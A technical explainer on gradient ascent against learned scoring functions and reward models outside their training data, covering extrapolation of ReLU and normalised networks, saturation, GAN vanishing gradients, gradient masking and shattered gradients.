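# Gradient-based optimisation against learned scoring functions outside their training distribution

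## What is a learned scoring function, and what does it mean to follow its gradient?

A learned scoring function, or scorer, is a neural network that takes an input and returns one number, which its users treat as a measure of how good the input is. The input may be a photograph, a protein, a sequence of robot movements or a piece of text. Engineers train a scorer when the quality they care about is slow, expensive or dangerous to measure directly. For example, a laboratory has to synthesise a new protein to find out whether it works, while a scorer fitted to the results of earlier experiments estimates this in a fraction of a second.

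The true objective is the quality itself, which may be a laboratory result, the outcome in a simulator, or a person's considered judgement. Here s(x) is the score of an input x, and q(x) is its true value. In some fields, nobody can write q down as a formula. For example, developers of image generators want pictures that are more beautiful or better composed. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that no loss function expresses these goals, so developers optimise measurable substitutes, including networks that mimic human preferences.

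A scorer can rank existing inputs and help make new ones. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can follow its gradient: it calculates how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, nudges the input in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Researchers who design proteins or materials this way call the problem offline model-based optimisation, "offline" because they get no new measurements of q during the search. Following the gradient is still the most common of several search methods, according to *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

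### Changing the weights and changing the input

Training begins with N inputs xᵢ and their measured values yᵢ. A network with weights w gives each input a score s(xᵢ; w). The usual measure of error, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set out in their review of the field, is the mean squared difference between score and measurement:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (s(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

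The training algorithm keeps the inputs fixed and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower L. Each update is w′ = w − η ∂L/∂w, where the small number η sets the size of the step.

Once training ends, the roles swap. The weights stay frozen and the input moves. The optimiser picks a starting input, often the best one in the dataset, and applies the rule

x′ = x + η∇s(x)

again and again. Here ∇s(x) is the input gradient, a list with one entry for each part of the input, each entry being the rate at which the score changes as that part changes. If the entry for a certain pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Repeated use of the rule is gradient ascent. (Many papers have a loss to lower where others have a score to raise; they use the same rule with a minus sign, and call it gradient descent.)

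Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a score with respect to either a network's weights or its input, which makes training and input optimisation easy to confuse. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) distinguished their method from the training of image classifiers by noting that it adjusts the image and keeps the trained weights fixed. They also noted that a deep network's score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so the gradient at one image gives only a linear approximation that fits best close to that image. The optimiser therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

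The optimiser uses the score's input gradient at every step, but the error L depends only on the scores of the training inputs. It doesn't directly constrain the slope of the score, or the scores of inputs outside the dataset. This hardly matters where the data are dense, because accurate scores at two neighbouring inputs force the average slope between them to be about right. Where the data are sparse, the slope isn't constrained in this way. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, for networks that predict what a robot's actions will do. These networks are trained only to predict accurately, so there is no particular reason for their input gradients to behave well.

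### What the optimiser moves

For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, chose a class, and started from a blank image. They then used gradient ascent on the image to increase the network's score for that class minus a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values. They used the raw class score instead of the probability the network derives from it, because the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. The method works just as well on any unit inside a network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule in that general form and cautions that the ascent can be expected to find only a local maximum.

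A protein is a chain of amino acids, and because amino acids are discrete, a sequence cannot be changed by the small steps that following a gradient requires. *Relaxed Sequence Sampling for Diverse Protein Design* (Ko, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way round this. The designer replaces the sequence with a table of real numbers that has a row for every position in the chain and a column for every amino acid, and a function called softmax turns each row into proportions. The table goes into AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's folded structure. The score combines AlphaFold2's confidence in the structure with measures such as the number of contacts between the protein and its target. The gradient runs back through AlphaFold2 to the table. No real protein has a position that is 60% one amino acid and 40% another, so the search passes through inputs that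 no laboratory could make before it settles on a real sequence.

In robotics, the input is a list of actions. A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. To plan H steps ahead, Agrawal and colleagues start with H random actions and run them through the world model in order, feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. They measure the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal, then use the gradient to adjust all H actions so that this distance shrinks. The score is in effect the negative of that distance. Although no single network outputs the score, any errors in it about the world come from a trained network.

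Text is the most awkward case, because language models read it as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and gradients cannot act on tokens directly. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) nevertheless differentiates a reward with respect to a response, and adds a second term that keeps the response close to fluent language. Another approach uses the gradient only to suggest changes. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and uses the gradient with respect to that vector to estimate which replacement tokens would help. It then samples a batch of swaps from the most promising candidates, runs the network on each altered text and keeps the best. Running the network is necessary because the gradient describes only the effect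 of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

Sometimes the gradient is used to update the weights of a generative model, while the scorer's own weights stay fixed. The scorer is then called a reward model, which developers train on human preferences or labels and use as a target for the generative model. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) had an image generator with weights θ produce a picture, scored the picture with a fixed reward model, and passed the gradient back through the picture into θ. By the chain rule, the resulting update is the reward model's input gradient at that picture multiplied by the rate at which the picture changes with θ. Each update to θ alters every picture the generator makes afterwards, whereas ascent on pixels alters only one picture.

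Black-box search tries many inputs and uses only their scores, not the input gradient. For example, an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best candidates and varies them. Black-box search works on scorers that have no gradient, but it usually has to score far more inputs than a gradient-based method does. Using gradients, Clark and colleagues reached high scores on one measure of image aesthetics more than 200 times faster than earlier work that used reinforcement learning, which learned from the scores alone.

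### What the data cover

The training distribution is the range of inputs developers trained the scorer on, together with how often each kind occurred. For a network that predicts a flat's rent from its floor area, it might be flats of 20 to 120 square metres, most of them near 60. The network will also return a number for a flat of 5,000 square metres, because its arithmetic works for any input, but no training example directly constrained that number.

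An input like the 5,000-square-metre flat is out of distribution because it is unlike the training inputs, and nothing in training determined its score. An input can also be out of distribution even if each of its parts appeared in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. For a network trained on those images, a camel on a snowy street is out of distribution, even if many of the images show snowy streets.

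With images and proteins the data are sparser still. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, but photographs of one person's face vary in only a handful of ways, such as the angle of the head, the lighting and how open the mouth is. The photographs therefore lie near a thin, curved region with far fewer than 10,000 dimensions, called the data manifold. A picture made of random pixel values will almost certainly be static, far from any photograph. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes valid designs as lying on a thin manifold. Where the scorer overestimates inputs off the manifold, gradient ascent is liable to go there and return a design that is poor or invalid.

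Developers normally check a scorer on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. If they split the dataset at random, the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Low error on them shows that the network has done more than memorise answers, but it is evidence of accuracy only in the region the data cover. The rent predictor might be accurate to within 30 euros a month on held-out flats and wrong by any amount at 5,000 square metres. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the average error over inputs outside the region that the training distribution covers. Estimating it requires measurements of q outside that region, which are not available in offline optimisation.

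### An example in one dimension

Suppose the true objective is q(x) = x for inputs between 0 and 1, and falls above 1, where q(x) = 2 − x. (A drug that helps up to a certain dose and harms above it would behave roughly like this.) All the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and training produces the scorer s(x) = x. Its error is zero on the training data and on any held-out data from the same range.

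Now climb. The gradient of s is 1 everywhere, so with η = 0.1 every step adds 0.1 to x. Start at 0.9.

| Steps taken | x | Score s(x) | True value q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

The first step raises the true value to its maximum. Each of the other 19 steps adds 0.1 to the score and subtracts 0.1 from the true value. By the end, the score is almost three times as high as any in the training data, while the true value is lower than that of the worst training input, which had q = 0. Raising the score through the scorer's errors, with no gain in the true objective, is called exploitation. The procedure worked correctly, and someone who could see only the scores would think it had been a great success.

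If q(x) had been equal to x everywhere, the dataset, the fit and the climb would have been the same, and x = 2.9 would have been an excellent answer. We cannot distinguish that case from the actual one by testing only inputs between 0 and 1.

The straight line is more realistic than it looks, because Xu and colleagues found that the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly straight lines soon after leaving the training data. ReLU networks are a very common type, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the central problem of its field with a similar picture, in which a scorer is fitted on a limited region and its optimum outside that region does badly on the true objective.

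Stopping at x = 1 would avoid the trouble and would be ideal in the example. But in practice people run these searches to find something better than their best existing input, and in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) the key difficulty is that the data may barely cover the region where the true objective is high. Going beyond the data can also work. The protein-design system *BindCraft* (2024) optimises sequences against AlphaFold2's trained weights, and between 10% and 100% of its designs, depending on the target, worked in laboratory tests.

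The result of following the gradient therefore depends heavily on the shape of the score outside the training data. In the example, the gradient stayed at 1, so the score kept rising however far the input moved. Outside the data, a gradient can also vanish or change sharply from one input to the next.

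## Far from the data, does the score flatten out or keep rising?

The score can do either, even in the same network. Once the input has moved far enough in one direction, the score of a plain ReLU network changes at a constant rate, like the straight line in the one-dimensional example. On unfamiliar photographs, however, predictions often settle near an average value.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

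Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is off when the weighted sum it receives is negative, and on when that sum is positive. Take a network with one input and two such units:

s(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5 max(0, x − 1)

When x is below 0, both units are off and the score is 0. Between 0 and 1, only one is on and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are on and the slope is 0.5. Neither unit switches again, so the slope stays at 0.5 however large x becomes.

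Large networks work the same way. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer adds up multiples of the layer before, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a particular pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides. The input gradient is the same everywhere inside a region and changes only at a border, where some unit switches. A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

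Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove a result about classifiers. For a fixed input x, the scaled input αx moves along a ray from the origin as α grows. Each region is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

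In that last region, the logit of class k (its raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities) is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is the gradient of that logit and aₖ is a constant. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other class at a steady rate as α grows. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so a lead that grows without limit gives a probability that tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same gradient in the region. It also leaves out directions in which two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x, which is why the result holds for almost any ray and not for all of them.

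Xu and colleagues reached their similar conclusion by analysing what training converges to. The argument about rays depends only on the architecture, so it applies to practically any weights, but it doesn't establish how far away the last region begins. Hein and colleagues tested how far one has to go in practice by multiplying all the pixel values in images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

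Scaling an image soon pushes its pixels outside the valid range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when the researchers clipped the scaled images back into that range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them on every dataset tested.

The conclusion about confidence doesn't carry over to a scorer with a single output, because it has no rival classes. The argument about rays still applies, so along each ray the score must eventually level off or else rise or fall at a constant rate, and gradient ascent follows directions in which it rises.

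### Steep or flat, depending on the output

Suppose an input is moving through the last region of a two-class classifier, where the logit in favour of one class grows as 0.5δ with the distance δ. The sigmoid converts this logit into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5δ)), whose gradient is 0.5p(1 − p).

| Distance δ | Logit | Gradient of the logit | Probability | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
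| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.00002 |

At δ = 20 the probability has almost stopped changing, which is called saturation, while the logit's slope is unchanged. Both columns of gradients come from the same network, with the same weights, and the two outputs rank all inputs in the same order. Only someone optimising the probability would conclude that the gradient had vanished.

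The probability also saturates at the low end. At δ = −20 it is 0.00005 and its gradient is again about 0.00002. An optimiser that stalls there is stuck at one of the worst inputs, whereas one that stalls near a probability of 1 has little left to gain. Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes the low end, because the gradient becomes 0.5(1 − p), which is still almost 0.5 at δ = −20.

A claim that a network is flat far from the data is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to the raw output or the output of a final sigmoid. Many scorers return the raw output, and how their score behaves far from the data depends on what is inside the network.

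### Networks that level off by design

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks with different activation functions to reproduce x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then looked at their predictions outside that range. A ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data, about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27, while the true value is 36. With sigmoid units, which saturate one after another, the predictions levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

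Those plateaus are more than twice as high as any value in the training data, where x² never exceeds 9. A score that flattens out can therefore still lead an optimiser away from the data until it stops on a high plateau.

Many language models use a smoother activation function called GELU. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a whole network of them usually diverges in both directions. This is because a trained network usually contains units facing both ways, and each group produces a slope on its own side. Of the 15 networks they trained, 14 diverged in both directions, and in the exception all the units happened to face the same way. At x = 200 and x = −200, one of these networks returned about 1,100 and 1,180, which were far below the true value of 40,000 even though the prediction was still rising.

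Adding a layer norm changes how the score behaves far from the data more reliably than changing the activation function does. A layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 doesn't change its output. Beyond a certain point, moving further in the same direction therefore hardly affects later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer norm anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, training the same network on some datasets makes its output grow without limit. Their proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. In tests on ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, the outputs of networks without a layer norm continued whatever trend they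 had at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with one quickly levelled off.

Levelling off can improve predictions. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below a threshold and tested them on larger ones. Networks with and without a layer norm were about equally accurate on small proteins, but on the larger ones the predictions explained about 50% of the variation in the target with a layer norm and 31% without. The researchers note that the trend does continue on some problems, and they don't claim that a bounded prediction is correct. Their worst-case bound grows with the number of training examples, so it still allows scores well above any in the data.

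Batch norm, a similar technique, keeps the logits bounded on the training set, but an input far from that set can still produce extreme logits, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*.

### The drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without using its input. For a scorer trained on squared error, that is the mean training score, and for a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. On this evidence, they questioned the common belief that networks are erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar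 inputs.

They tested this on eight datasets. In some, the unfamiliar inputs were photographs with synthetic damage such as noise or blur. In others, the inputs differed naturally from the training data. A network trained on photographs was tested on sketches of the same kinds of object, one trained on skin lesions was tested on lesions of patients from other countries, and one trained on Amazon reviews was tested on reviews by other customers. The networks included convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text, trained with three different loss functions.

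For each test set the researchers measured how unfamiliar it was and how close the predictions were to the constant. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test set from the training set and recorded the average probability it gave to the right answer for the test inputs. A value of 0.5 means that it couldn't distinguish them, and 1 means that it distinguished them perfectly. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions were to the constant, and this trend held fairly consistently across datasets and loss functions. (In the Amazon test, the unfamiliar set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified. The researchers did this to make the shift larger, but it may also have selected reviews on which the model was less confident.)

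Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose as the inputs became less like the training data. This fits a drift towards the best constant answer, which includes a wide margin of error, but doesn't fit all the outputs shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way training tunes each layer's weights to a small number of directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces internal values that mostly point in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the output consists mostly of the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant answer. They saw the same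 pattern in networks with batch norm, with layer norm and without normalisation.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a scorer, in this report's sense, to predict the reward for each of several actions. The actions were to put a picture in one of ten classes, earning 1 point if right and losing 4 if wrong, or to abstain for 0 points. Choosing a class at random earns −3.5 points on average. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards for the ten classes drifted towards −3.5. A program that always took the action with the highest predicted reward therefore abstained more and more often.

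If all scorers returned towards the average score on all unfamiliar inputs, exploitation would be rare, because an optimiser that started from one of the best inputs in the dataset would lower its score by leaving the data.

Some inputs didn't follow the trend. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the input gradient to change every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. The altered images were less like the training data than the originals, but the network's predictions moved away from the constant. Its internal signals grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because the gradient had aligned the images with the network's weights.

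The other exception involved no optimiser. Blurring a photograph of a face moved an age-estimation network's prediction towards the average, while adding specks of noise raised the predicted age. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### How both results can hold

An image can leave the training distribution through the size of its pixel values or through their arrangement. Multiplying the pixel values by a growing factor increases them without limit while keeping the pattern. A sketch has pixel values in the same range as a photograph, but arranged in an unfamiliar pattern.

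The two findings are compatible in a network with ReLU units and no biases, where multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the output by exactly α. Suppose a typical training image gives a logit of 10, and an unfamiliar image of the same overall magnitude gives 0.1 because most of its signal is lost on the way through the network. The unfamiliar image gets a probability of 0.52. If all its pixel values are multiplied by 100, the logit becomes 10 and the probability 0.99995. The drift appears when comparing images of the same magnitude, and the straight line appears when scaling up a single image. Kang and colleagues proved their theoretical results for networks built mostly in this way, and only for inputs up to a fixed magnitude.

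A related theory from Ziomek and colleagues suggests that when the input has very many dimensions, a wide ReLU network's predictions stay nearly constant until the input's magnitude is quite large. Most of the unfamiliar inputs that people test may lie within that range. Rocha and colleagues also consider both findings correct. They expect divergence in networks with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded output, and convergence in networks with many inputs or a limit on the output.

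They add that convergence may be the more dangerous of the two, because a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. That is a fair point about a network whose predictions people read. In optimisation, a score that keeps rising is usually the greater danger, because a search for high scores discards inputs with middling ones.

Whether the score flattens out also depends on how the inputs are chosen. The drift measurements are averages over images that nobody had optimised against the network. An optimiser searches for the inputs with the highest scores, so even if 9,999 unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 score close to the average, it can end up at the remaining one. The altered digits suggest that this happens in practice, since a single step along the gradient was enough to reverse the drift.

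### When flatness stops the search

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an example of how a flat score affects an optimiser. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which returns the probability D(x) that an image x is real. The discriminator trains on real and generated images. The generator then trains to raise the discriminator's score, using the score's gradient with respect to the images it produces. GAN developers found that a more accurate discriminator was a worse guide for the generator.

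Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their simplest theorem assumes that the real and generated images occupy two regions separated by a gap of width d.

1. Widen each region by d/3 on all sides. The widened regions still don't touch, because a gap of at least d/3 remains.
2. A smooth function D* exists that equals 1 throughout the widened region of real images and 0 throughout the widened region of generated ones.
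3. The discriminator's training objective is the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. Neither term can exceed 0, and D* makes both exactly 0, so no discriminator can do better.
4. Around every generated image there is a ball of radius d/3 in which D* is 0. Its gradient there is zero, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

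A probability can't go below 0, so if a smooth discriminator gives an image a probability of exactly 0, its output is at a minimum there and its gradient must be zero.

Real and generated images may overlap in places, so Arjovsky and Bottou proved a second version that doesn't need a gap between them. It assumes that both sets of images lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, much as two curves on a sheet of paper cross only at isolated points. Away from the crossings, a perfect discriminator is again flat.

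A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one, D*, so the gradient it passes to the generator isn't exactly zero. If the errors in its value and gradient add up to less than ε at every point, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the images respond to changes in the generator's weights. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01. The bound shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches D*, leaving the generator with less to learn from.

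To test this, the researchers trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by a factor of up to 100,000.

The gradient vanished because the discriminator had learned to classify the generated images as generated with near certainty. It didn't lack data on these images, which were part of its training set. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs so that real and generated images overlap.

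GAN developers already had another remedy, which was to train the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026) shows that under the original objective, the generator receives the gradient of the discriminator's logit multiplied by D. When the discriminator classifies an image as almost certainly fake, D is almost 0, so the product is tiny even where the logit is steep. With log D, the multiplier becomes 1 − D, which is almost 1 for the same image.

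Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with log D. This time the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator trained. The logit had therefore been steep all along, even though the probability was flat, but following these gradients made the images markedly worse.

*Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) attributes vanishing gradients and instability to these changing multipliers. Its method replaces them with a constant weight of 1 and needs no discriminator. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent family of image generators trained with discriminators still suffers from vanishing gradients. The developers of those generators counter the problem by penalising steep discriminators, altering the discriminator's training images and resetting the discriminator.

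In Lin and colleagues' new method, the discriminator scores the direction in which an image is changing at each moment as it emerges from noise, rather than the image itself. They trained this version without the penalty on steepness, and it worked best with a well-trained discriminator. Training succeeded with 16 discriminator updates for every generator update but collapsed with 8. In the 2017 experiments, a better discriminator guided the generator less well. That result therefore doesn't hold for all accurate scorers, and seems to depend on what the discriminator scores and how its output reaches the generator.

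### Why a plateau is not protection

A score that flattens out far from the data would keep the scorer safe from exploitation only if the gradient there were exactly zero and the optimiser had no other source of information.

A tiny gradient still has a direction, and many optimisers ignore its size. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. In the example above, plain gradient ascent on the probability with η = 0.1 moves the input by about 0.000002 at δ = 20. Adam's first step from the same point, with its usual settings, is 0.09996. (Its later steps shrink if the gradient keeps falling, because the running average still contains the earlier, larger values.)

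Rescaling fails only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. At δ = 40 the probability is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, and the formula 0.5p(1 − p) then gives 0. The logit still has a gradient of 0.5, so anyone with access to the logit can keep optimising.

A vanishing gradient can also hide high-scoring inputs that exist elsewhere, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a scorer might return 0 for every x from 0 to 10, except for a peak between 7 and 8. Gradient ascent from x = 2 never moves, but that doesn't show the scorer is safe from exploitation, because a black-box search that tries 50 random values has a 99.5% chance of landing on the peak. Random guessing becomes impractical with thousands of dimensions, but an attacker can instead start the search from an input that already scores well, or train a second network on similar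 data, follow its gradients and test the results on the original scorer.

Several defences against inputs altered to fool image classifiers appeared to work because they made the gradient useless to attackers. Attackers then found such inputs by other means. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). In the same year, Hein and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, adversarial training was the only unbroken defence among those without a mathematical guarantee.

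Flat scores can also be a nuisance for people who aren't trying to exploit the scoring function. For example, AlphaFold's predictions may barely change in response to a mutation, or a reward model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning may reach a plateau.

A score that looks flat at every point tested may still rise between those points. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and on noise images, for which it had to give all ten classes equal probability. On new noise images its average confidence was 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. They then ran 200 steps of gradient ascent on the confidence, starting from such images and changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose to 0.985. The images still looked like noise, but the classifier was more confident about them than about real photographs, for which the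 average was 0.946.

Here, following the gradient led off the apparent plateau, so this wasn't gradient masking. The plateau existed only at the points the training had covered. On handwritten digits, the same training kept confidence nearly flat, and the search raised the average only from 0.100 to 0.102.

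## Why are the gradients rough, and why do they point away from real data?

An input gradient can mislead an optimiser in two ways. It can change so much between neighbouring inputs that its direction at one barely predicts its direction at the next. It can also point off the data manifold, towards inputs unlike any real ones.

Rough gradients and gradients that point away from real data can occur separately. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, that x₂ is 0 in all real inputs, and that the true objective is x₁. The score x₁ + 0.3x₂ has the same gradient everywhere, so it is smooth, but following that gradient moves the input away from x₂ = 0. The score x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) doesn't depend on x₂, so following its gradient from a real input keeps x₂ at 0. But its slope in x₁ is 1 + 10 cos(1000x₁), which oscillates rapidly between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of inputs.

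That wavy score stays within 0.01 of the true objective, so a scorer can be very accurate and still have a nearly useless gradient. For the same reason, predictions that drift towards a constant on unfamiliar photographs can still have steep, erratic slopes.

### How depth shatters the gradient

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

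The network's gradient is a sum over paths, each running through one unit in every layer. A path contributes the product of the weights along it only if all its units are on. When the weights are random, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the same paths are on for both.

Suppose two inputs each turn on half the units in every layer, as if by independent coin flips. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other. A path contributes to the gradient at both inputs only if all its units are on for both, so the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is 1/2^L. That is 0.5 for one layer, about 0.001 for ten and about 0.00000006 for 24.

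The coin-flip assumption holds on average in networks with batch norm, but not for every pair of inputs. Two inputs in the same linear region have the same gradient however deep the network is, but depth reduces the distance over which gradients stay similar. In the 24-layer example, neighbouring inputs were only 0.016 apart.

Skip connections slow the loss of correlation. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. In the simplest network with skip connections, called a residual network, each layer doubles the variance of the gradient and multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1.5. After L layers, the correlation is therefore (3/4)^L, which still shrinks exponentially with depth.

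Adding batch norm makes a much larger difference. If the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β, the correlation in a network of L layers falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. For a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. They found the same difference between residual and plain convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, using input gradients for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs.

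### What remains after training

All these results are for untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, but didn't analyse trained networks.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found that training smooths a network mainly around the training data. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, then moved its input around an ellipse that passed through three training images. They measured the size of the gradient of the class probabilities and how often the input crossed a border between linear regions. Both dropped sharply near the training images. There were no such drops around randomly placed ellipses, which passed nowhere near a real digit.

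Maps of the borders before and after training showed that the training images lay in areas with few borders afterwards. An optimiser that leaves the data is therefore likely to move from a smoother part of the score to a rougher one, at least in networks like these.

Some roughness remains even close to real photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to see, and measured a trained image classifier's gradient along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The classifier labelled every image along the line correctly, but the gradient entries for one pixel changed considerably.

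The sharp corner in the ReLU function is partly responsible. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how far they had rounded off that corner. On three image datasets, with ten training runs for each setting, sharper corners gave grainier gradients on average. (The researchers measured how much the gradient varied from pixel to pixel at one input. They also proved that, for data such as images, this graininess reflects sharp changes in the network's output as the input changes.)

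So the graininess is at least partly a real property of the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is still uncertain whether it corresponds to anything useful the network has learned. The answer matters to people who use gradients to explain a network's decisions, but the graininess causes trouble for an optimiser either way. Unless the optimiser's steps are tiny, each one can cross several borders and lower the score. Momentum methods, which reuse earlier gradients to choose the next step, work badly when neighbouring gradients are unrelated. Robots that plan by gradient through a learned world model can have the same problem.

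### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy was to add random noise to the input n times, calculate the gradient at each noisy copy and take the average:

g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇s(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ. With enough copies, this average is the gradient of a smoother function, the mean score of the inputs around x. Averaging 50 gradients makes their fluctuations about seven times smaller if those fluctuations are independent. The method was developed for heat maps that show which pixels affect a classification. The clearest maps came from noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

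The wavy score x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) shows why the amount of noise matters. With σ = 0.01, the copies are spread over several waves, so the fluctuations cancel and the average slope approaches the correct value of 1. With σ = 0.0001, all the copies are at almost the same point on one wave, so averaging leaves 99.5% of the fluctuation, even with a million copies.

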